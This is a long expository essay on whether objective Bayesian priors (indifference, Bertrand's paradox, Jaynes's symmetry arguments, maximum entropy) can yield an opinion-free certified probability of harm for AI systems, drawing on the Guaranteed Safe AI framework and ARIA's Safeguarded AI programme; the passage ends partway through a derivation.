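# Objective Bayesian priors and the search for an opinion-free probability of AI harm

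## The prior inside a certified harm probability

In Bayesian inference, a person assigns weights to competing hypotheses, observes data, and revises the weights using Bayes' theorem. Statisticians call the weights before the data the prior and the weights after the data the posterior. Bayesians have long disagreed about where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians treat it as the opinion of whoever does the inference, and accept that two sensible people may start from different priors. Objective Bayesians look for a formal rule that yields a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. The best-known candidates are the principle of indifference (equal weight for cases that nobody has reason to tell apart), the principle of maximum entropy (the most spread-out distribution that fits the known constraints), and the Jeffreys and reference priors, which statisticians derive from the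 way the data arise. The philosopher Jon Williamson's theory fits degrees of belief to the evidence about chances and otherwise keeps them as non-committal as that evidence allows.

The quarrel matters to AI safety because some researchers want to certify an AI system by the probability that it causes harm. Many versions of the proposal compute that probability by Bayesian inference, so it depends on a prior. If the prior is somebody's opinion, the certificate is partly opinion too. An objective prior, meaning one that a formal rule produces, might remove the opinion.

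Suppose a system has handled 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without causing harm. Its developer wants a certificate that the harm probability, θ, is below one in a million per demand. A system at that limit would cause one harm per million demands on average, and the record covers only a hundredth of that number.

### How a certificate would arise

The most general account of such certificates is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof, a probability bound or some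 comparable assurance that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the other parts of the car, the surrounding traffic, the weather and the behaviour of people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to be probabilistic, with some parts written by experts and others learned from data.

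The paper grades verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound: the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated value. A formal proof that failure cannot happen is the special case in which the bound is zero. Both assume that the world model is correct, so a flawless proof can be worthless if the model is false. By the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in ten thousand, and no proof inside the model can establish which value of ε is right.

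Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning the world model by Bayesian induction where engineers cannot write it by hand. The method assigns a prior probability to each of many candidate theories T, then updates on data D to get P(T | D), the probability of each theory given the data. The harm probability is the average of the chances of harm under each theory, weighted by P(T | D). Bengio and others have since proposed a cautious bound on harm that uses the same quantities. Exact Bayesian induction usually takes too much computation, but neural networks and sampling methods can approximate it. With more computation, the approximation should converge to the true posterior, which here means only the posterior that exact calculation would give from a particular prior. Two laboratories with unlimited computing power and different priors can therefore converge to different harm probabilities.

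The framework does not promise a number free of human judgement. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model helps by making them explicit. It calls for collective deliberation to settle how much risk society accepts. One of its proposed tests for a machine-learned model is whether it gives enough credence to models that people have already made, such as those in the scientific literature, which brings expert opinion back in as a check. The paper also calls for room for Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be given a probability. For human behaviour, for instance, the verifier could check the specification against every behaviour in a permitted set without weighting them. That removes the prior over those behaviours, though somebody still has to decide which behaviours the set includes.

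### What the programmes have delivered

The official effort closest to the framework is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. For machine learning, this meant a probabilistic guarantee that a particular action would do no harm, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The article reported a £59 million budget and a promise of a proof of concept in one domain by the programme's end.

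The plan has since changed considerably. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, records in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that phase went to mathematical tools instead. She also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Her thesis keeps the harm bound, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, as an example of what the new modelling languages should be able to express.

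By autumn 2026 the results were foundations and early applications. The theory teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages, and several of their projects have closed while others continue, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports that one applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and that ARIA has dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises the current call, which has a cut-off of 31 October 2026 and is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models. Such a proof needs no prior because it is conditional on the threat model, but estimating the probability of a breach still requires a probability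 that the threat model holds.

As far as its published accounts show, ARIA has not issued a certified harm probability for a working AI system. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA opened a related programme for high-assurance AI in February 2026 by inviting proposals (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Dalrymple has warned that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), which relayed an interview in The Guardian. The certified harm probability therefore remains a design, and nobody has yet had to defend its prior before a regulator.

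### Chance, credence and Bayes's rule

A chance is a probability that is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on what anyone believes, while a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. If the die is fair, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on what is on the hidden sides, and looking at them doesn't change it.

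The observer's credence depends on something further. Lohn offers 1/3 as a natural estimate, since one of the three visible sides has a star. Write q for the observer's credence that any given hidden side has one. The credence in rolling a star is then (1 + 3q)/6, which equals 1/3 only if q is 1/3, that is, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. An observer who thinks each hidden side as likely to have a star as not gets 5/12. Both observers have seen the same three sides. (Lohn goes on to recommend measures of uncertainty other than probability for cases like this, where ignorance outweighs randomness.)

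In the running case θ is the chance, and the certificate has to come from a credence about it. Bayes's rule connects them:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

P(T) is the prior weight of a theory. P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the theories, and dividing by it makes the posterior weights add up to one.

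If each demand independently carries the same probability θ of harm, the probability of 10,000 harmless demands is (1 − θ)^10,000. For θ of one in a hundred this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the record all but rules that value out. The probability is 0.37 for θ of one in ten thousand, 0.90 for one in a hundred thousand, and 0.99 at the limit of one in a million. Certification depends on distinguishing values near the limit, but a system with ten times the permitted harm probability would produce the same clean record nearly as often as one that just passes.

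An illustrative example with only two theories shows what the prior does. Under the "safe" theory θ is one in ten million, and under the "risky" theory it is one in ten thousand. The data have a likelihood of 0.999 under the safe theory and 0.368 under the risky one, so they multiply the odds in favour of the safe theory by about 2.7, whatever the odds were before.

| Prior weight on the safe theory | Posterior weight on the safe theory | Average harm probability on the next demand |
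|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 97 in a million |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 27 in a million |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 4.0 in a million |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.47 in a million |

The average falls below one in a million only in the last row. This requires a prior weight of more than about 97.6% on the safe theory, so a developer who may choose the prior can ensure a pass. The certificate's wording also matters. At a prior weight of 0.90, an assessor can truthfully report 96% credence that θ is under the limit, even though the average harm probability is four times the limit, because the remaining 4% credence is in a theory whose harm probability is a thousand times that of the safe theory.

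This method requires a prior. The likelihoods 0.999 and 0.368 are the probabilities of the record given each theory, not the probabilities of the theories, and they do not add up to one. Rescaling them so that they do gives 0.73 and 0.27, the same result as an even prior. The posterior odds are the prior odds times 2.7, so the same 10,000 demands can lead to any posterior strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the prior.

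A statistician can avoid priors by reporting a confidence bound, a limit from a procedure that errs at most a stated share of the time. With no harm in 10,000 demands, the 95% bound is about 3 in 10,000, which is about 300 times too high for this certificate, and it assigns no probability to any value of θ. People reasoning informally about test records often move from a confidence bound to a claim about probability, or the reverse, without noticing. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a vehicle drives a million miles safely without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. Yet a vehicle with a rate of exactly one in a million would complete that drive without failure 37% of the time, and calling a lower rate probable already requires a prior. They add that the inference may depend on unreasonable assumptions, since human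 drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such vehicles after getting used to them.

### Why people want the number to be nobody's

People's stated priors about AI differ widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. These estimates concern the fate of humanity rather than one system's next action, so they don't measure how far assessors would differ over the running case, but they do show how far apart people can stay when there is little evidence. If two such groups were in charge of certification, one could pass a system that the other would fail.

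Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI lack the authority policy requires. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability has to be able to explain it to the people whose freedom is restricted. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic, and reject each in this case. An inductive estimate draws on past cases, as a car insurer's does, but no past cases are similar enough. A deductive estimate draws on a trusted model of how the event comes about. Asteroid risk has such a model, because physics and thousands of small impacts allow extrapolation to large ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no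 comparable theory exists. The third kind of estimate is subjective judgement, which they regard as a guess that the forecaster avoids having to explain.

They argue that a good track record does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but showing this from their scores with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score (two standard ways of grading probability forecasts). Someone who overstates every small risk by a factor of thousands can therefore keep an excellent record, so past success at forecasting elections or wars gives little reason to trust anyone who certifies a harm probability of one in a million.

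Defenders of forecasting reasonably answer that governments must act, or decline to act, under uncertainty whether or not anyone writes down a number. The alternative to a number is usually a word like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Stated probabilities let two people locate their disagreement. They can say in advance which event would change their minds and by how much, and others can hold them to it afterwards. On this view, a wide spread of estimates shows how little anyone knows, but is a poor reason to stop asking. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They also accept forecasts as an academic activity or an aid to private decisions, but they question how the estimates are justified.

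The defence works well for forecasts used in discussion. A certificate is harder to defend this way, because it must bind people who do not share the forecaster's views, and being open about an opinion does not oblige anyone else to adopt it. The running case has somewhat better evidence than extinction does, because 10,000 demands are a real record of similar events. But that record is far too short to support a probability as low as one in a million, and below the level it can support, the assessor must again rely on judgement or a rule.

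### Three meanings of "impersonal"

People who ask for an impersonal harm probability may want any of three things, and it is easy to claim the strongest after establishing only the weakest.

A rule is **reproducible** if everyone who follows it gets the same number. The rule "give the two theories equal weight" yields 27 in a million for any assessor who applies it to the running case. This is useful because a developer can no longer pick the prior after seeing what it takes to pass. But reproducibility is easy to achieve. The rule "always give the safe theory a weight of 0.99" is just as reproducible, and nobody would accept it for that reason.

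A probability is **uniquely required by the evidence** if anyone who has the same evidence and arrives at a different number has made a mistake in reasoning. If the even split is required in this sense, a person who began with 0.90 on the safe theory, with no further evidence, made such a mistake. Subjective Bayesians disagree, as long as the person's credences obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes's rule.

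To pass this test, the number must **equal a chance in the world**, meaning the system's real tendency to cause harm. The figure of 27 in a million fails whichever theory is true, because θ is either 0.1 or 100 in a million, and over a long enough run the system's harm rate would settle near one of those values. The figure could match a different frequency. If half of all systems submitted for certification were of the safe type and half of the risky type, the average harm rate among those that survived 10,000 demands would be 27 in a million. But that would be a fact about the population of submitted systems, which someone would have to investigate.

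When the evidence is incomplete, the probability it requires will differ from the actual chance of harm, unless the two happen to match by luck. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power encourages the public to read a certificate in its strongest sense, as a statement of how often harm will happen.

### The argument for a rule-based certificate

The case for putting an objective prior into a harm certificate rests on three claims:

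1. *Uniqueness.* A formal rule fixes one prior.
2. *Neutral inputs.* The rule's inputs are not themselves matters of opinion.
3. *Authority.* The resulting number deserves authority in a certificate.

Whether a rule meets the uniqueness requirement is a mathematical question. A rule fails if it gives several priors for one problem, no prior, or an improper prior (one with infinite total weight) that does not yield a usable posterior when combined with the data.

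It is harder to judge whether a rule's inputs are neutral, because every rule needs some. In the two-theory example, somebody had chosen to consider two theories and had set the risky one at one in ten thousand, though the even split between them looked neutral. If the risky theory is set at one in a hundred thousand, the same even split gives an average of about 4.8 in a million instead of 27. Other rules need other inputs, such as the quantity used to describe the problem, the constraints treated as known, or the plan for collecting data. If reasonable people can dispute these, the opinion has moved from the prior to the inputs. That may still be an improvement, since a dispute over a listed input is easier to audit than a dispute over a hunch.

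Authority does not follow from the other two claims. A rule could yield exactly one prior from undisputed inputs, and the resulting harm probability might still have little to do with how often certified systems cause harm. Anyone who derives authority from the rule has to say which kind of impersonality it secures and why that kind is enough. Reproducibility might be enough for a public convention that the affected parties have agreed to, but then the authority comes from their agreement. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a number used to govern people needs a justification they cannot reasonably reject. A prior that the evidence uniquely requires would meet that standard, if any rule can supply one.

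## The principle of indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference is the simplest rule for producing a prior, and the even split between the "safe" and "risky" theories came from applying it. If nobody has reason to tell n cases apart, the principle assigns each a probability of 1/n. When the possibilities form a continuous range, the usual version assigns a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length.

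The best argument for the principle is that theories with equal evidence should get equal credence. Suppose an assessor has the same evidence for two theories but gives one a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Swapping the theories' names wouldn't change the evidence, so the evidence can't explain the difference, which must come from the assessor. An opinion-free certificate seems to need a rule that forbids such differences.

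A subjective Bayesian can reply that having no reason to prefer one theory is not a reason to believe both equally. But this means conceding that the evidence does not support the 0.6, which is a problem for anyone who thinks other people should accept that number.

The principle has also led to successful predictions. In the chapter *Indifference*, van Fraassen (1989) describes a problem posed by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, in which someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every angle and every distance from the nearest line is equally probable, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. Experimenters who dropped real needles found frequencies very close to this. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gives a more important example in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases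 by judging which states of the molecules were equally possible, without any data on how often those states occur.

Such successes make it easy to confuse a credence with a chance. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli calculated the probability that all six known planets would orbit within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. Since 7.5 is a twelfth of the possible 90 degrees, he raised 1/12 to the sixth power and got about 3 in 10 million. Van Fraassen points out that the calculation could rest on either of two ideas. One is that someone who knows nothing about the planets' origin should spread belief evenly over the angles, and the other is that unconstrained natural processes produce all angles equally often. The argument from equal evidence supports only the idea about belief.

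### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that still dominates discussion of the principle. He considered an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line from one point on the circle to another) is drawn at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

One method is to pick the chord's endpoints. If the triangle is rotated so that one corner is at an end of the chord, the chord is longer than the triangle's side when it passes through the triangle. The chord can make any angle between 0 and 180 degrees with the tangent at that point, and the triangle's corner takes up 60 of those degrees. If all angles are equally probable, the probability that the chord is longer than the side is 1/3.

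Another method is to pick a radius, pick a point on it, and draw the chord through that point perpendicular to the radius. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if the point lies less than half a radius from the centre. If all points on the radius are equally probable, the probability is 1/2.

One can also choose a chord by picking its midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The long chords have midpoints within an inner circle of half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

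The conflict is easiest to see when all three methods describe the same quantity, the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord. In the table the radius is 1.

| Uniform quantity | Probability that the chord lies within distance x of the centre | Value at x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle at the endpoint | (2/π) arcsin x | 1/3 |
| Distance along the radius | x | 1/2 |
| Position of the midpoint by area | x² | 1/4 |

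Spreading belief evenly over angles, distances or areas gives three different priors over the same unknown chord. Someone who knows only that the chord is "random" has no reason to prefer one of these priors to the others.

### The cube factory and the choice of parameter

Van Fraassen gives a version that needs almost no geometry. A factory makes cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm? If edge length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 cm, the answer is 1/2. But face area can be up to 4 cm² and volume up to 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face area of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³. The answer is therefore 1/4 if face area is uniformly distributed and 1/8 if volume is.

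All three answers rest on the same information, since edge, area and volume each determine the other two. The principle still gives one event three different probabilities, and a person who accepted all three would contradict themselves.

The general fact behind this is a rule for changing variables. If a quantity x has probability density p(x), and y is another quantity that rises or falls steadily with x, the density of y is

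p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

When p(x) is constant, p(y) is constant only if the factor |dx/dy| is constant, which means that y is a linear function of x. Changing centimetres to inches therefore keeps a uniform distribution uniform, but cubing, inverting or taking logarithms makes it non-uniform. A uniform prior thus depends on the parameterization, which is the choice of quantity used to describe the problem.

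The harm probability θ has the same problem as the cubes. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the prior credence that a system meets the limit of one in a million is one in a million. An assessor thinking in orders of magnitude might instead make the logarithm of θ uniform, with θ ranging from one in a billion to 1. Three of those nine factors of ten lie below the limit, so the prior credence that the system meets it is 1/3. Starting the range at one in a trillion raises that credence to 1/2. An assessor using any of these three priors could truthfully claim to have treated the cases evenly.

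Most writers on Bertrand's paradox have concluded, as Bertrand did, that the question is ill-posed because it combines several questions, each of which has an answer once someone specifies what "random" means. Van Fraassen argues that this amounts to giving up the principle of indifference, which was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability. If the description must already specify which quantity is uniform, the principle adds nothing.

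### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Jaynes thought that critics had applied the principle at the wrong level. He agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally probable, and proposed applying indifference to problems instead. If two people have problems that they cannot tell apart from the information given, they must assign the same probabilities. Bertrand's problem does not specify the direction from which an observer looks at the circle, or the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these.

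To apply the idea, Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle of radius R on the floor. He described each chord by its midpoint, at distance r from the centre and in direction φ. He then used three requirements to determine f(r, φ), the probability density of the midpoints per unit of area inside the circle.

Two observers who face different directions see the same problem, so they must use the same function f. Because of this rotational symmetry, f cannot depend on φ.

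*Rescaling.* Draw a smaller circle with the same centre. Any straw that crosses it also crosses the larger one, so the probabilities for the small circle are those for the large circle, conditional on a hit. They must also be a scaled-down copy of the large circle's probabilities. Together these conditions give

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where q is some positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The radius method corresponds to q = 1 and the area method to q = 2. The endpoint method fits no value of q, because chords with that distribution on one circle would have a different distribution on a smaller circle inside it.

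Translation moves the circle a short distance b. A straw that crosses the circle in both positions makes two chords, with midpoints at distances r and |r − b cos φ| from the two centres. Matching sets of chords have equal probability in both positions only if q = 1.

The answer is therefore 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle while standing. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

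Buffon's needle shows why this method appeals to physicists. If we assume a uniform distribution for how far one end of the needle lies above or below the other, measured across the lines, instead of for the needle's angle, the probability of a crossing becomes 1/4 instead of 1/π. But if the floor is turned under the needle, that distance is no longer uniformly distributed, whereas the angle still is. In this case, symmetry does determine which of the two parameterizations to use, and the resulting probability matches the experiments.

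### The symmetries depend on the procedure

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three demands can produce all of Bertrand's answers. The effect of translation depends on how the chord is chosen. When someone tosses a straw, moving the circle leaves the straw where it fell but shifts the chord's midpoint. Suppose the experimenter instead throws a dart and rotates a straw around it until the dart marks the middle of the chord. If the circle moves now, the midpoint stays in place and the chord changes. For this procedure, translation invariance requires equal areas to have equal probability, which makes q = 2 and gives the answer 1/4.

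To get the answer 1/3, Drory imagines an experimenter who stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, walks to the edge in the direction it points, and spins it again to get the direction of the chord. Only angles matter, so a change of scale has no effect, and the position of the circle is settled before the first spin. The remaining symmetry is that nobody has specified which way the experimenter faces for either spin, so both angles are uniform.

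He also ran an experiment to compare with Jaynes's straw tossing. He stood a thin stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall, 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339. An answer of 1/2 predicts about 180. Jaynes's experiment showed that his mathematics describes the tossing of straws, but it did not show that 1/2 is the right answer to Bertrand's question, because a different way of choosing chords has its own mathematics and its own successful test.

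Jaynes had partly anticipated this. He accepted that pure reasoning cannot guarantee an experiment's result, and that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution. His prediction applies to people who lack the skill to control where the straws land relative to the circle, but Bertrand's question contains no information about the tosser.

Shackel (2007) argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* that the paradox still refutes the principle. He argues that only two strategies could resolve it. The first divides Bertrand's question into several clear ones, and he offers a general refutation of it. The second looks for a reason to prefer a single answer to the original question. Shackel does not claim to have refuted this strategy conclusively, but he finds that neither Jaynes's symmetries nor applying indifference to the choice among the ways of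 being indifferent provides such a reason.

Some researchers still work on that higher level. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, reports that averaging over the different ways of tossing a stick onto a circle gives 1/2 again. He also holds that any solution must first specify how the random choice is physically made, and that the paradox will return whenever someone leaves this implicit. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) continues the dispute with a response to Shackel.

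Other authors defend the principle by weakening it. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same when the circle is rotated. All three of Bertrand's methods meet this requirement, and so do enough others that every answer from 0 to 1 is permissible. This removes the contradiction but leaves the probability undetermined.

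Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, also deny that the paradox undermines the principle. They read it as a proof that a tempting assumption, which they call labelling invariance, is false. This is roughly the assumption that if two people label the same possibilities differently, and each uses the uniform distribution natural to their labels, their probabilities will agree. Without this assumption, they think, getting different answers from different descriptions is no more alarming than having different models in science. But they also argue that no version of the principle can guarantee that its probabilities describe the world accurately or predict it successfully.

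### Problems without a circle

Rotation and changes of position don't apply to a probability of harm or to the cube factory, but the cube factory does have an arbitrary unit of length, which helps somewhat. Van Fraassen explains that if a positive quantity's unit is irrelevant, its distribution must be log-uniform. Such a distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 1 to 10 counts as much as the range from 10 to 100. If the cubes have edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge below 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, and calculating by area gives the same result. The lower limit must be above zero, because a log-uniform distribution that extends down to zero has infinite total weight.

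The rescue fails for a mixture of water and wine. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half of the mixture is water is 0.27 if the share of water is log-uniform, but 0.5 if the ratio of wine to water is log-uniform. Jaynes did not see how to apply his method to such a mixture. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy every symmetry at once.

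His link between symmetry and frequency is even harder to transfer to AI, because it depends on the tosser's lack of control. A developer who trains an AI system until it stops failing its tests deliberately exerts a great deal of control over the outcome. There is therefore no reason to expect the harm probabilities of the resulting systems to follow whichever distribution is mathematically symmetrical.

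Drory's advice to settle the selection procedure first and then use symmetry to work out the distribution does apply to AI systems. Here the procedure is the process by which developers build systems, test them and decide which ones to submit for certification. If an assessor knew enough about that process, they could derive a prior from it, but they would have to learn about it through investigation, not from the principle of indifference. Gyenis and Rédei's defence also applies, since it doesn't depend on a circle. It allows an assessor to use a uniform prior on θ without contradiction, but a colleague could equally use a uniform prior on log θ.

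### Indifference about harm within T years

In the harm problem, the choice of parameter can be as innocent-looking as a unit of time. As an illustration, suppose that a system causes harm at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that it gets through T years without harm is e^(−λT). An assessor who has no idea whether harm will occur within T years can apply the principle to this chance, and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Harm within T years is then exactly as credible as no harm. (A bare fifty-fifty credence would not be enough to fix the prior, because many different priors on λ agree with it.)

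The rate λ exceeds a value x exactly when the chance of T harmless years is below e^(−xT). If that chance is uniformly distributed, this happens with probability e^(−xT). The prior on λ is therefore exponential, with density T e^(−λT) and mean 1/T.

If the system runs for t years without harm, the likelihood is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the prior gives a posterior proportional to e^(−λ(T+t)), which is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(T+t). The table shows the results after one harm-free year.

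| T, in years | Mean harm rate before the record | Mean harm rate after one harm-free year | Credence before the record in harm within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 a year | 0.5 a year | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.1 a year | 0.09 a year | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million a year | one in a million a year | one in 100,000 |

The last column shows that the assessor cannot be indifferent about every period, because indifference about one fixes the probability of harm in the others. Someone who is indifferent about harm in the next year is 91% confident of harm within ten years, and someone who is indifferent about harm in the next ten years gives harm in the next year only a 9% probability.

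In the formula 1/(T+t), T and t enter only through their sum, so a year in the prior counts exactly as much as a year of harm-free operation. An assessor who chooses T = 10 and sees one harm-free year gets the same distribution as one who chooses T = 1 and sees ten. The exponential prior is the result of giving all rates equal weight and then observing T years without harm. Choosing T therefore amounts to crediting the system with T years of safe operation that never took place. If T is a million, one actual harm-free year barely changes the estimate.

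In this calculation, saying "I have no idea whether this system will cause harm in the next million years" has the same effect as a million years of clean records. The statement is misleading because the longer period can make it sound more modest.

The running case works the same way, with demands in place of years. If an assessor assigns a uniform prior to θ, the mean harm probability after 10,000 harmless demands is 1/10,002, about a hundred times the limit. If the assessor instead assigns a uniform prior to the chance of getting through a block of m demands without harm, the mean after the same record is 1/(m + 10,001), which falls to the limit of one in a million when m is about 990,000. The prior then contributes the equivalent of 99 harmless demands for every real one in the developer's record. The number of real demands also depends on a choice about what counts as one occasion to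 act, since a long task might be one demand or a thousand.

A defender of the principle could look for a natural period, such as the term of the certificate or the expected service life of the system. A regulator might well write such a period into the rules, so that every assessor got the same number. But a longer certificate would then lower the calculated harm rate, even though it is not evidence that the system is safer. A long enough harm-free record would also make the choice of period unimportant. For example, after a thousand harm-free years, T = 1 and T = 10 give means that differ by less than 1%. For a limit of one in a million a year, though, the record would have to run to about a million years before the choice stopped mattering.

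Jaynes's method would remove T by requiring a prior that is the same whether the assessor measures time in hours or years. Such a prior for a rate exists, but its total weight is infinite, and the posterior's total weight remains infinite as long as the system has caused no harm.

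## Maximum entropy and the choice of cases

The principle of indifference applies only when an assessor knows nothing that separates the cases. People who assess machines usually know something, such as an average loss or the failure rate of a part, and they need a rule that uses these facts without adding opinions. In 1957 Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, under which an assessor adopts the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called the rule impersonal and held that personal opinion has no place in applied statistics.

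The measure of spread comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. If n cases have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one case is certain. For two cases, it is 0.33 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it peaks at 0.69 for an even split. If the assessor knows only the list of n cases, entropy is highest when each has probability 1/n, so the principle of indifference is a special case of the maximum entropy rule.

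Known facts enter as constraints on the distribution. Jaynes required them to be testable, meaning that one can determine whether any given distribution agrees with them. "The average loss is 2" is testable, but "the chief engineer was pleased with the trials" is not, although it might matter a good deal.

### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes's best-known example is a die that scores 4.5 on average, where a fair die would score 3.5. Many sets of six probabilities have this average, including half threes and half sixes. To find the set with the greatest entropy, attach one Lagrange multiplier, α, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, and another, λ, to the requirement that the average be 4.5. Then maximize

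−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0

Each pᵢ is therefore a constant times e^(λi), and the constant must make the six probabilities add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(λi) / (e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ))

An average of 4.5 requires λ to be about 0.371, which makes each face 1.45 times as probable as the one before it. The probabilities of faces one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The same steps work for any quantity f whose average the assessor knows. The probability of each case is then proportional to e^(λf), and this exponential form will matter for large losses.

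### Why entropy?

Shannon derived his formula for entropy from three conditions that any measure of uncertainty should meet. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of cases when they are equally probable. It should also be the same whether someone learns the result all at once or in stages, so that uncertainty about a die's face equals the uncertainty about whether it is odd or even plus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Apart from the choice of unit, only entropy meets these conditions. The derivation gives no reason to maximize uncertainty, however, so a subjective Bayesian can accept entropy as the measure and still deny that ignorance obliges anyone to be as uncertain as possible.

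In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to supply the missing reason by setting conditions that a method of inference should meet. The method should give a single answer, and the same one in every coordinate system. The answer should also be the same whether the assessor analyses two unrelated systems together or apart, and whether they analyse a subset of the cases separately or with the rest. Shore and Johnson concluded that the assessor must minimize the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one, which roughly means changing the old one only as much as the new facts require. If the old distribution is uniform, this is the same as maximizing entropy. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, reported that these axioms do not suffice for discrete problems, which include the die. They repaired the proof by adding an axiom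 that information already consistent with the old distribution should leave it unchanged.

The proof assumes that the assessor already has a distribution, so it cannot produce a first prior. Its condition on unrelated systems also makes them statistically independent unless a constraint links them. This assumption can be dangerous for safety devices, which often fail together.

Jaynes's own argument counts sequences. If someone rolls the die M times and face i comes up mᵢ times, the number of sequences with those totals is

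W = M! / (m₁! m₂! … m₆!)

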